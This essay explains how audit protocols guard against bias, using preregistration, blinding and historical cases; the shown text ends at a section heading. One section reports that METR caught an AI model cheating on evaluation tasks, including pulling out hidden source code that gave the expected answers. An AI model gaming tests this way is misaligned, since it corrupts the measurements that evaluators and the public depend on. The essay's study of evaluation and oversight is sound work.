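# How audit protocols keep charisma, fatigue and convenience from overruling evidence

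## What an audit protocol is and what it has to withstand

An audit is a structured check of a claim, a product or an organisation against stated criteria, and its result goes to someone who relies on it. Accountants audit company accounts for investors, and outside specialists have begun to do something similar for companies that build AI models. An audit protocol is the set of written rules for an audit: what the auditors check, who does it, in what order, against what standard, and what happens if it fails. Much of a protocol is technical, but people sometimes approve work despite having evidence of a fault, and part of any serious protocol exists to prevent this.

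A hypothetical firm makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. Its test team runs 60 pumps overnight, and the log records that the low-battery alarm stayed silent in four of them. The chief engineer, who designed the firm's last two pumps, looks at the first page and says the test rig is malfunctioning again. The technician who should read the remaining pages has been on shift for eleven hours and skims them. A retest would take nine days, and the first shipment leaves on Monday. On Friday evening the team signs the approval form and files it with the log.

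Nobody here lacked information or lied. We can separate the causes by changing one detail at a time. If a new hire had blamed the rig, someone would probably have asked for its calibration record. The team instead accepted the chief engineer's standing and confidence in place of evidence, which is the pressure of charisma. A rested technician would have read the later pages properly, so fatigue also contributed. And if a retest had taken an hour, the team would have run it. Schedule, money and the wish to be finished make up the pressure of convenience.

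### How each pressure works

Charisma affects both what people believe and what they say. A colleague who trusts the chief engineer may sincerely conclude that the rig is at fault, while another may doubt it and keep quiet. What silences the second colleague is usually called the authority gradient, the difference in standing that makes a junior person slow to challenge a senior one. Albright's *Authority Gradient* (2025), a page written for pilots, adds that the difference can be real or merely perceived. The term was already common in aviation when the Institute of Medicine brought it into health care with a 1999 report on preventable medical errors, according to MDDUS's *Axing the totem pole*. BMJ's *Improving patient safety* (2019) argues that juniors should be able to speak up without fear of retribution, but that a flat hierarchy can do as much damage as a steep one because good leadership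 also protects patients.

Fatigue is simpler because it involves no motive. Attention declines over a long shift, and a tired technician is as likely to miss an entry showing that the pump is sound as one showing that it is faulty. Unwillingness to look is a separate problem, since even a rested person can decline to open the log.

Aircraft accidents show why the difference matters. *Flight Control Locks* (2015), an alert from the NTSB, the American air accident investigator, covers four aircraft whose pilots tried to take off with the controls still locked. One pilot said he went through the before-takeoff checklist but chose not to move the controls to see whether they were free, because he feared knocking his tablet off its mount. In another of the accidents, which killed all seven people on board a Gulfstream jet, investigators found that the crew had neglected the complete control check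 before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The NTSB called this intentional and habitual. More sleep might well help with the interruptions, distractions and divided attention that the same alert links to forgotten steps, but it would not obviously have changed the crew's habit.

The Gulfstream crew had made roughly 170 takeoffs without the full check and come to no harm. This is how normalisation of deviance develops, as people gradually accept departures from a rule because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* names production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture as factors that contribute to it. It is hard to catch because each exception becomes the standard for judging the next one,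 so nobody ever decides to lower the standard. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but in a passage that Times Higher Education quotes, she describes engineers and managers who together arrived at a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". An auditor who asks only whether anyone broke a rule would miss this. At the pump firm, the word "again" is important because it shows that the team had blamed the rig before.

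### Motivated reasoning

Convenience mostly works through motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports the conclusion one wants. It rarely leads people to deny what is in front of them. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that might persuade a neutral observer, and that they don't notice that the wish has influenced which facts they recalled and which rules they applied. The pump team, for example, could tell itself that the rig was faulty, but not that the alarms had sounded.

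*Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the classic 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper and reports a replication. The 1979 experimenters surveyed 151 people and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for and half against. Each participant read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it does not. One study followed changes over time and the other compared places. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so that a difference in method could not explain the ratings. Participants also read criticisms of each study, then rated how well it had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Guess and Coppock found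 much the same gaps among 50 supporters and 68 opponents recruited online in 2014.

Guess and Coppock dispute the 1979 experimenters' other conclusion, that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart. That conclusion rested on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of information, participants' views moved in the direction of the evidence. This is encouraging for auditors, because there would be little point in showing the log to a reluctant manager if unwelcome evidence only hardened people's views. The finding of lopsided grading still stands, and a protocol can do something about it.

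People seem to judge evidence lopsidedly because they ask different questions of it. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. They tested the idea on 44 Cornell students with a logic puzzle that most people fail. The students first learned whether they scored high or low on "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their feelings are. They then had to test a supposed finding that everyone of one type had died early. Each of four cards represented a dead person, with the person's type on one side and early or late death on the other, and the students saw only one side of each. The right choice is to turn over the card showing the type in question and the card showing a late death, because only those can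 refute the rule. Most people overlook the late-death card. Of the students whose own type was safe, 10% chose correctly, compared with 46% of those for whom the rule meant an early death. The experimenters had assigned the rules at random, so the second group was presumably no cleverer, but its members had a reason to look for an exception.

People's wishes also affect when they stop looking for evidence. Ditto and Lopez told people that a paper strip would react to their saliva and show whether they had an enzyme deficiency, but the strip never changed colour. According to Dan Gilbert's account, reprinted by Decision Science News in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people who were told that green meant health waited much longer for it than people who were told it meant illness. A test team that reruns its failures but never its passes is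 doing the same thing, even though each rerun looks diligent on its own.

### Why resolving to be careful does little

Telling everyone to be careful and fair may not remove bias. Kunda reviewed several studies in which bias persisted even when people were urged or paid to be accurate. Effort helps only if people have a better method available and recognise that it is better.

Another difficulty is that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight well-documented biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. One of the eight was the halo effect, where a good impression of a person in one respect affects how people judge everything else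 about them, which is close to what happened with the chief engineer. When a later class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap shrank but remained. There was no such gap for procrastination or for underestimating how long a job will take, which are faults people notice in themselves afterwards.

Telling people about the bias did not cure it either. In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average of their peers. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and were asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Most of these participants were Stanford students, though 76 travellers at San Francisco airport showed a similar pattern, and *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites later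 work that found it in children. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, suggests that people fail to find their own bias because they search their thoughts for it, and bias mostly operates outside awareness.

Being aware of a bias may not be enough to prevent it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports that people sometimes know they are favouring a belief and approve of doing so on moral grounds. A reviewer might do this if she feels that loyalty obliges her to trust a colleague.

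A rule made beforehand can do more, mainly because the people writing it don't yet know whom it will hurt. Suppose the pump firm had written in March, when nobody had a shipment to protect, that any silent alarm fails the batch unless the rig also misreads a pump known to be good. On Friday evening the team could still ignore the rule, but they would have to do so openly, and they could test the remark about the rig by running a known good pump on it.

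The experimental support for this is indirect. Kunda reports that people who expect to justify a judgment to others reason more carefully, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that a specific procedure, considering the opposite possibility, corrected people's judgments more than a general instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (2014) describes two medical trials in which the investigators saw the results for "treatment A" and "treatment B", wrote one interpretation for each possible assignment of the labels, and signed the document before they learned which treatment was which.

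None of this makes a rule enforce itself. The Gulfstream crew had a perfectly good one.

### The case for trained judgment

Many experienced people distrust audit protocols, with some reason. A procedure can cover only the situations its writers thought of. When something new happens, a person following the list may carry out the wrong steps perfectly, while a good engineer notices that a pump sounds odd even though no criterion covers sound. On this view, the chief engineer's confidence is itself evidence, since she has seen the rig fail before. Unequal scrutiny can also be defended, because it is reasonable to look harder at a result that contradicts many earlier findings.

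That last defence is partly right, but it doesn't easily explain the card experiment, where students had little earlier evidence linking their temperament to an early death and strongly wished that there were no link. Training doesn't remove the problem either. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced graduate students and practising scientists also rated research reports as better when the reports agreed with what they already believed. In a trial that EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises, Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 journal reviewers one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. The reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and gave its methods lower marks. And anyone who relies on an audit wants to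 know how the product did, which is hard to work out from a verdict that already includes the auditor's expectations.

The Gulfstream crew noticed the problem during the takeoff run but put off stopping until it was too late, even though sudden trouble is supposed to be where judgment does best. The NTSB advises pilots to have a plan for aborting a takeoff, because people surprised by an abnormal event tend to respond late or badly. But locked controls are a foreseeable problem, and the objection keeps most of its force for truly novel ones. It is probably sensible to let experts decide where to look and how, while rules written earlier define what counts as a failure and who may overrule that finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like this for AI companies, with a standard process within which auditors choose their own methods and widen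 the scope as problems emerge. It also warns that auditing could decay into a "checkbox exercise".

### Audits and their neighbours

How much room there is for judgment also depends on the instrument, and people use the names loosely. A checklist is a list of steps to carry out or confirm. It leaves the least room for judgment, and any of the other instruments may include one. An inspection is a direct examination of a thing or place in its present state, such as opening a pump to look at the alarm wiring. In peer review, specialists in the same field judge the quality of a piece of work, largely by standards they bring with them. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people responsible for the system usually write it, so it is something to audit and cannot replace an audit.

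An audit may draw on all of these, but it differs in that its criteria are external to the auditor and someone else depends on the answer. Brundage and colleagues want a stricter version for AI, in which third parties with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

The table matches each pressure to the safeguards that bear on it most directly. Several of them help with more than one.

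| Pressure | How the fault gets through | Safeguards aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Charisma | A respected person's word replaces a test, or a junior who has doubts keeps quiet | Blinding (hiding names or results from the judge); independent review by people who did not do the work and do not gain from its approval; a route for dissent that bypasses the senior person |
| Fatigue | The checker looks and does not see, or forgets a step | Checklists; planned rest and shorter sessions; seeded faults (known defects planted to find out whether the check detects them) |
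| Convenience | The team accepts a weak excuse, stops looking once the answer suits it, or skips the check | Pass marks fixed before the results are in; an auditor whom the audited firm neither picks nor pays; back-checks (unannounced repeats of part of an auditor's work by someone else) |

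## Fixing the questions and the pass marks before the results are in

Suppose the pump firm has no rule about silent alarms, and the team decides on Friday evening what should count as a failure. Four of the 60 alarms had stayed silent, so somebody proposes passing any batch in which at least 90% of the alarms sound. The figure isn't absurd, and the batch passes with 93%. But if eight alarms had stayed silent, the team could have chosen 85% with equally good arguments. Almost any batch would pass a test set this way, so a hospital learns very little about the pumps from a pass.

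Choosing the question afterwards does similar damage, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Medical researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one that striking less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of passing a single test. Now suppose a trial measures 20 outcomes, such as blood pressure, strokes and days in hospital, and that they are independent, so that the result on one gives no clue to the others. The drug fails all 20 tests with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

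1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%

If researchers test five independent outcomes at a 5% error rate and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 23%. With ten outcomes it is 40%. If the researchers publish only the outcome that worked, readers will think they are looking at a test with a 5% error rate.

Real outcomes overlap, since people who have strokes also spend days in hospital, and this usually lowers the overall chance of a false positive. Researchers can also correct for multiple tests by requiring each of the 20 outcomes to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings that chance back to about 5%. But a reader can apply the correction only by knowing how many outcomes the researchers looked at. Even if everyone is honest, motivated reasoning is enough to make the correction fail.

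### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration means recording a study's plan in a dated public document before the results are known. The researchers write down what they expect, which outcome will decide the question (the primary outcome), which other outcomes they will measure, how many people they will recruit, whom they will exclude and which statistical test they will run. They deposit this plan in a public registry and then collect the data. Their article should report every outcome in the plan, explain any departure from it and label as exploratory anything they thought of later. Somebody then has to compare the article with the plan.

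Researchers can still search their data for unexpected results. They can't present those results as predictions, and they have to test them in a new study.

In a registered report, researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the design could answer it, and they can still ask for a larger sample or a better measure. The journal then either rejects the plan or promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan. When they submit the full article, reviewers check it against the plan.

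The promise is there to prevent publication bias, which Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, describe as making publication decisions based on a study's results. Preregistration alone restrains only the researchers, and a journal can still turn down a well-planned study because it found nothing. The reviewers in Emerson's trial, who found more errors in the paper that reported no difference, would have had no result to react to if they had read only the plan. (Hiding results from the people who analyse them is a separate technique.)

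### What changed when trials had to register

A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, used its arrival as a natural experiment. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. They included only trials costing more than $500,000 a year because researchers publish nearly all of these, whatever they find. A significant benefit on the primary outcome appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

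Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If those teams had not had to name a primary outcome in advance, they might have reported a success, and the later record could have looked much like the earlier one. Kaplan and Irvin add that investigators before 2000 could also combine several outcomes into one that suited them, or change the direction of their hypothesis. Changing the direction alone doubles the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%, because a one-sided test allows a 5% chance of a false positive in whichever direction it tests, and the researcher picks that direction after seeing the data.

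Registration and the date coincide exactly in this comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation. They did check whether the later drugs faced stiffer competition and found that they did not, since 64% of the later trials compared the treatment with a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. The earlier treatments were not obviously better at saving lives either. The pooled effect on deaths from all causes, an outcome that is hard to redefine, was null in both periods, although many of the early trials were too small to detect a difference in deaths. Better routine heart care is still a possible explanation, because it makes any new treatment's added benefit harder to see. The fall from 57% to 8% is probably too large to credit to registration alone, but the twelve trials that found a benefit on an outcome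 other than the primary one suggest that registration accounts for a good part of it.

Psychology shows a gap of similar size. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled standard articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles. Part of the gap could arise because researchers choose the format and may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, which guarantee publication. But the 96% is very hard to believe even without the comparison, because if every hypothesis in the standard articles were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only about 80% of the results would be positive.

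Registration also fails when nobody reads the registry. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared trial reports in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had said they would measure. All five journals had endorsed the same reporting standards. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives the counts for the 67 trials, published between October 2015 and January 2016. The researchers left out 354 promised outcomes and silently added 357 new ones, more than five of each per trial. The count does not separate primary from secondary outcomes, so some of the swaps may have been trivial. Still, anyone at the journals could have checked the registry before publication. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials.

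This can be reconciled with the heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the primary result of every trial themselves, making the comparison that the journals had skipped. The trials' funder also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. A registry makes switching detectable, but a protocol still has to name someone to compare the report with the plan before anyone relies on the report.

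### A retraction over preregistration

*High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) seemed to prove that rigorous methods work. Over six years, labs at four American universities discovered and then replicated 16 new findings. UC Santa Barbara, one of the four, credited the project to "top experts in the field" and listed preregistration, large samples and faithful replication among their methods. The paper argued that its high replication rate justified confidence in such methods, and that departing from them might have caused earlier failures to replicate.

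Two other researchers, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, sent *Nature Human Behaviour* a critique of the paper. The critique led to an investigation of more than seven months, after which the journal retracted the paper, according to Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a statistics blog. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the article stated that its authors had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in its title, but they had not. The notice also lists "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" among the concerns.

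A team can preregister every experiment and still not specify how it will judge the project as a whole, including what counts as a successful replication and what to compare the success rate with. If it decides these things after seeing the data, preregistration does not protect the headline result, even if much of the underlying work was preregistered. The reviewers may have checked the paper less carefully because of who wrote it, but that is a guess. The retraction means that nobody should cite this paper as evidence that the methods work, but it does not show that the methods are useless or that the 16 findings are false.

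The problem the project set out to solve remains. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, of which 151 (55%) succeeded. Half the attempts had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so bad luck would explain few of the failures.

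### Weak theories and weak criteria

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. A theory that predicts only that two groups will differ in some way can pass a preregistered test and still be nearly useless, because almost any two groups differ a little and a large enough sample will show it. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, complains that published psychology studies support nearly all their hypotheses, although science progresses by being wrong. He points to decades of calls for better theories and for strong inference, neither of which preregistration supplies. Strong inference means designing experiments in which rival explanations predict different results.

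The usual reply accepts this and argues that preregistration helps anyway. *Registered Reports* presents the format as only a partial solution, but argues that negative results are valuable to theory. If a theory predicts an effect in a new setting and a large study finds none, some difference that the theorist dismissed as irrelevant may matter. Theorists can avoid that conclusion by revising the prediction after they see the result, and preregistration prevents this. It can therefore expose a weak theory, but researchers still have to develop a better one.

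The critics' point also applies to audits. The pump firm could write in March that every alarm must make a sound, then on Friday pass a batch whose alarms no nurse would hear from the corridor. The firm would have set the criterion honestly and in advance, but it would be worthless. Reviewers of a registered report assess the plan before any data exist, and an audit protocol should have somebody challenge the pass marks at the same stage.

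### Scoring a model that cheats

In AI evaluations, unlike drug trials, the model being tested may look for loopholes in the test. METR, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests AI models or reviews developers' safety claims), is known for measuring a model's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains the method. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, records how often it completes each one, and calculates the length of task it would complete half the time.

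In June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends enormously on how METR treats such attempts.

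| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Someone who wanted the model to seem unremarkable could quote the first figure, which Transformer puts roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A figure more than 20 times as large was also available to anyone who wanted to alarm people or impress investors. METR already had a standard rule, so it could not fairly be accused of picking the answer it liked, and it also published the other two figures.

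METR nevertheless considers none of the three robust. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. If METR misses a cheat, the score overstates that ability. Leaving the cheating attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Fixing a rule in advance stops people from choosing the answer, but it can't correct faults in the test itself, and some AI benchmarks have such faults.

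### Capability thresholds

Measurements like these matter because frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have tied their safeguards to them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The policies mostly consist of if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals that nobody intended and explain how it had reduced them. Like a preregistration, a threshold commits people to an interpretation before they know the result.

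Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports tests of that model, shows how hard it is to set pass marks in advance when a model is close to having the ability being tested. Anthropic had set marks on a series of research tasks so that it could be confident that any model that missed them couldn't do a researcher's job. Opus 4.6 met most of the marks. On one task, making computer code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup, above the mark of 300. Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out the ability to do a researcher's job, though passing them did not prove that the model had it.

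The company therefore relied mainly on a survey asking 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic had not set a pass mark, although it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers. Several of the five who disagreed with the majority had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each of them either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

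There was a reason to query those five answers, but Anthropic singled them out because they pointed towards more risk. A pump team that reruns only its failures has the same problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low seems right, although its method could not have established it. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model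 automating any relevant field.

Anthropic did better elsewhere in the same system card. In one trial, it asked biologists with PhDs to plan novel laboratory work, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. It had preregistered that the result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and some participants fully succeeded. The assisted group scored about twice as high, but the experts did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed, so the result did not meet the second condition. In another trial, on reconstructing a virus, Anthropic changed the threshold between rounds. It had previously said that fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would be an important warning sign, but after consulting experts it lowered this to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, too many to trigger the warning under either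 threshold. Because Anthropic published both thresholds, readers can see that the change did not affect the conclusion.

### When a company rewrites its own thresholds

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted in its public log of policy changes that it was increasingly difficult to rule out the researcher threshold with confidence. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, including that threshold. A rewrite of that size must have been under way for some time, so the timing alone does little to show that this difficulty prompted it.

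Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves several of the more demanding safeguards into the recommendations. The new threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously used this definition for the next threshold up. The company also promises to publish regular Risk Reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and it keeps its existing protections.

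Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also says that thresholds set in advance proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but a stronger model is available by the time they finish. Williams and Freund also report the argument that if crossing a threshold triggers a costly pause, the company has a reason not to notice that it has crossed it.

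Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that an unfavorable Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because the old policy already let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep.

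That would be a fair defence of dropping the pledge if nobody had believed it, but many people apparently did. The ambiguity did reveal how hard these capabilities are to measure. The argument about competitors is different, because they were a foreseeable problem in 2023 and a pledge to pause is valuable because it holds when pausing is difficult. Anthropic has since stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders can't rely on that freedom as they could on a commitment.

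A company nearly always has good reasons for moving a pass mark, so asking whether it has them doesn't help much. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testing is worse testing. That argument is plausible, but so was the pump team's argument for 90%. A protocol can instead regulate how the company changes the mark. It can require the company to keep every old version public, as Anthropic does, and to have changes approved by someone with no product waiting. It can also require that a new mark apply only from the next product onwards, while the current product must meet the mark in force when its testing began. Under that rule the pump firm could still adopt its 90% standard on Friday evening, but Monday's shipment would have to meet the March standard.

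## Hiding names and results from the people who judge

Blinding means withholding information that could bias the person who judges. Under the pump firm's March rule, someone still has to read the log and decide whether a half-second chirp counts as a silent alarm. Her decision may be biased if she knows that the chief engineer designed the pump, or that one more failure would delay Monday's shipment.

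Hiding whose work it is removes much of the pressure of charisma, because a reader can't defer to someone she can't identify. Hiding how the results are trending removes much of the pressure of convenience, because a reader who wants the batch to pass can't tell which decisions would help it. Neither measure reduces the effects of fatigue.

### One manuscript under two names

Vernon Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and other researchers have cited his work about 54,000 times. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42 citations when the two wrote a finance paper together. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) report an experiment in which a journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review that paper. Smith and Inoua also co-wrote the study. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's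 and some saw neither. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people whose invitation named neither author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% | 59% |
| No name | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions. A laureate's record would be reasonable evidence of sound work for someone with no time to read the paper, but the reviewers could check the conclusions against the data in the text. An editor who wants to give weight to an author's record can do so herself, and she will count it twice if the reviewers have already factored it in.

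Nobody knows how good the paper is, so the experiment can't show which rejection rate was right. It also used only one paper and an unusually famous author. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted it were more lenient. His disadvantage compared with anonymous review was then no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

More ordinary prestige seems to have a smaller effect. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference where four people reviewed each paper, two knowing who had written it (single-blind review) and two not (double-blind review). Knowing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a paper had a 50% chance of a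 favourable review with the names hidden, showing them would raise it to 62% for a paper with a famous author and 68% for one from a top company.

These figures may be less reliable than they look. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) argues that under plausible conditions the statistical test can produce a false positive with a probability of 0.5 or more, when the rate should be below 5%. Huber's experiment avoids much of this problem because everyone read the same manuscript. Another conference, ICLR, switched to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) covers 5,027 submissions and found that the most prestigious authors received lower scores after the switch, although other things may have changed at the same time.

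### When reviewers can guess the author

Many reviewers can guess who wrote a paper from its topic and the works it cites. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which a computer program identified authors correctly 40 to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time if they had at least 100 earlier papers. So blinding probably works worst for the people whose names influence reviewers most. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would give up double-blind review, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain and partly because it deprived reviewers of useful information, such as authors' conflicts of interest.

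Hiding names still has some value even when reviewers try to guess them, because a guess is less certain than a name on the title page and many guesses are wrong. An editor can check for conflicts of interest without involving the reviewers. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), a study of software conferences, found the extra administrative work minimal and supported continuing the practice.

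Inside a company, everyone may already know who did the work. At the pump firm, the technician can still read the log and write down her verdict before she hears what the chief engineer thinks of the rig.

### N-rays and a counting horse

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, France, announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. His evidence was that a faint spark or dimly glowing screen became slightly brighter when the rays reached it. Observers judged the brightness by eye in a dark room, and other French scientists soon reported seeing the effect.

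Robert Wood, an American physicist who had failed to see the effect of N-rays, visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism spread the rays out and that he could measure where each part of the beam landed. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the measurements continued as before. He also asked the observers to say when he put his hand in the path of the rays, and they could not. Wood described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, and most physicists lost interest in N-rays. The observers had known what the apparatus was supposed to do, and when Wood hid its real state from them, their observations no longer matched it.

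That same year, a horse called Clever Hans was famous in Berlin for answering sums by tapping his hoof. A commission looked for trickery by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, for example by holding up a number card without looking at it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst found that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the count reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they did.

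The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst found that he gave the same signals himself even after he understood them, so awareness did not prevent them here either. Unlike Blondlot's expectations, which affected what he saw, the questioners' expectations affected how the horse behaved. Double-blind medical trials guard against both problems by keeping patients and clinicians from knowing who receives the treatment.

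### How physicists hide an answer from themselves

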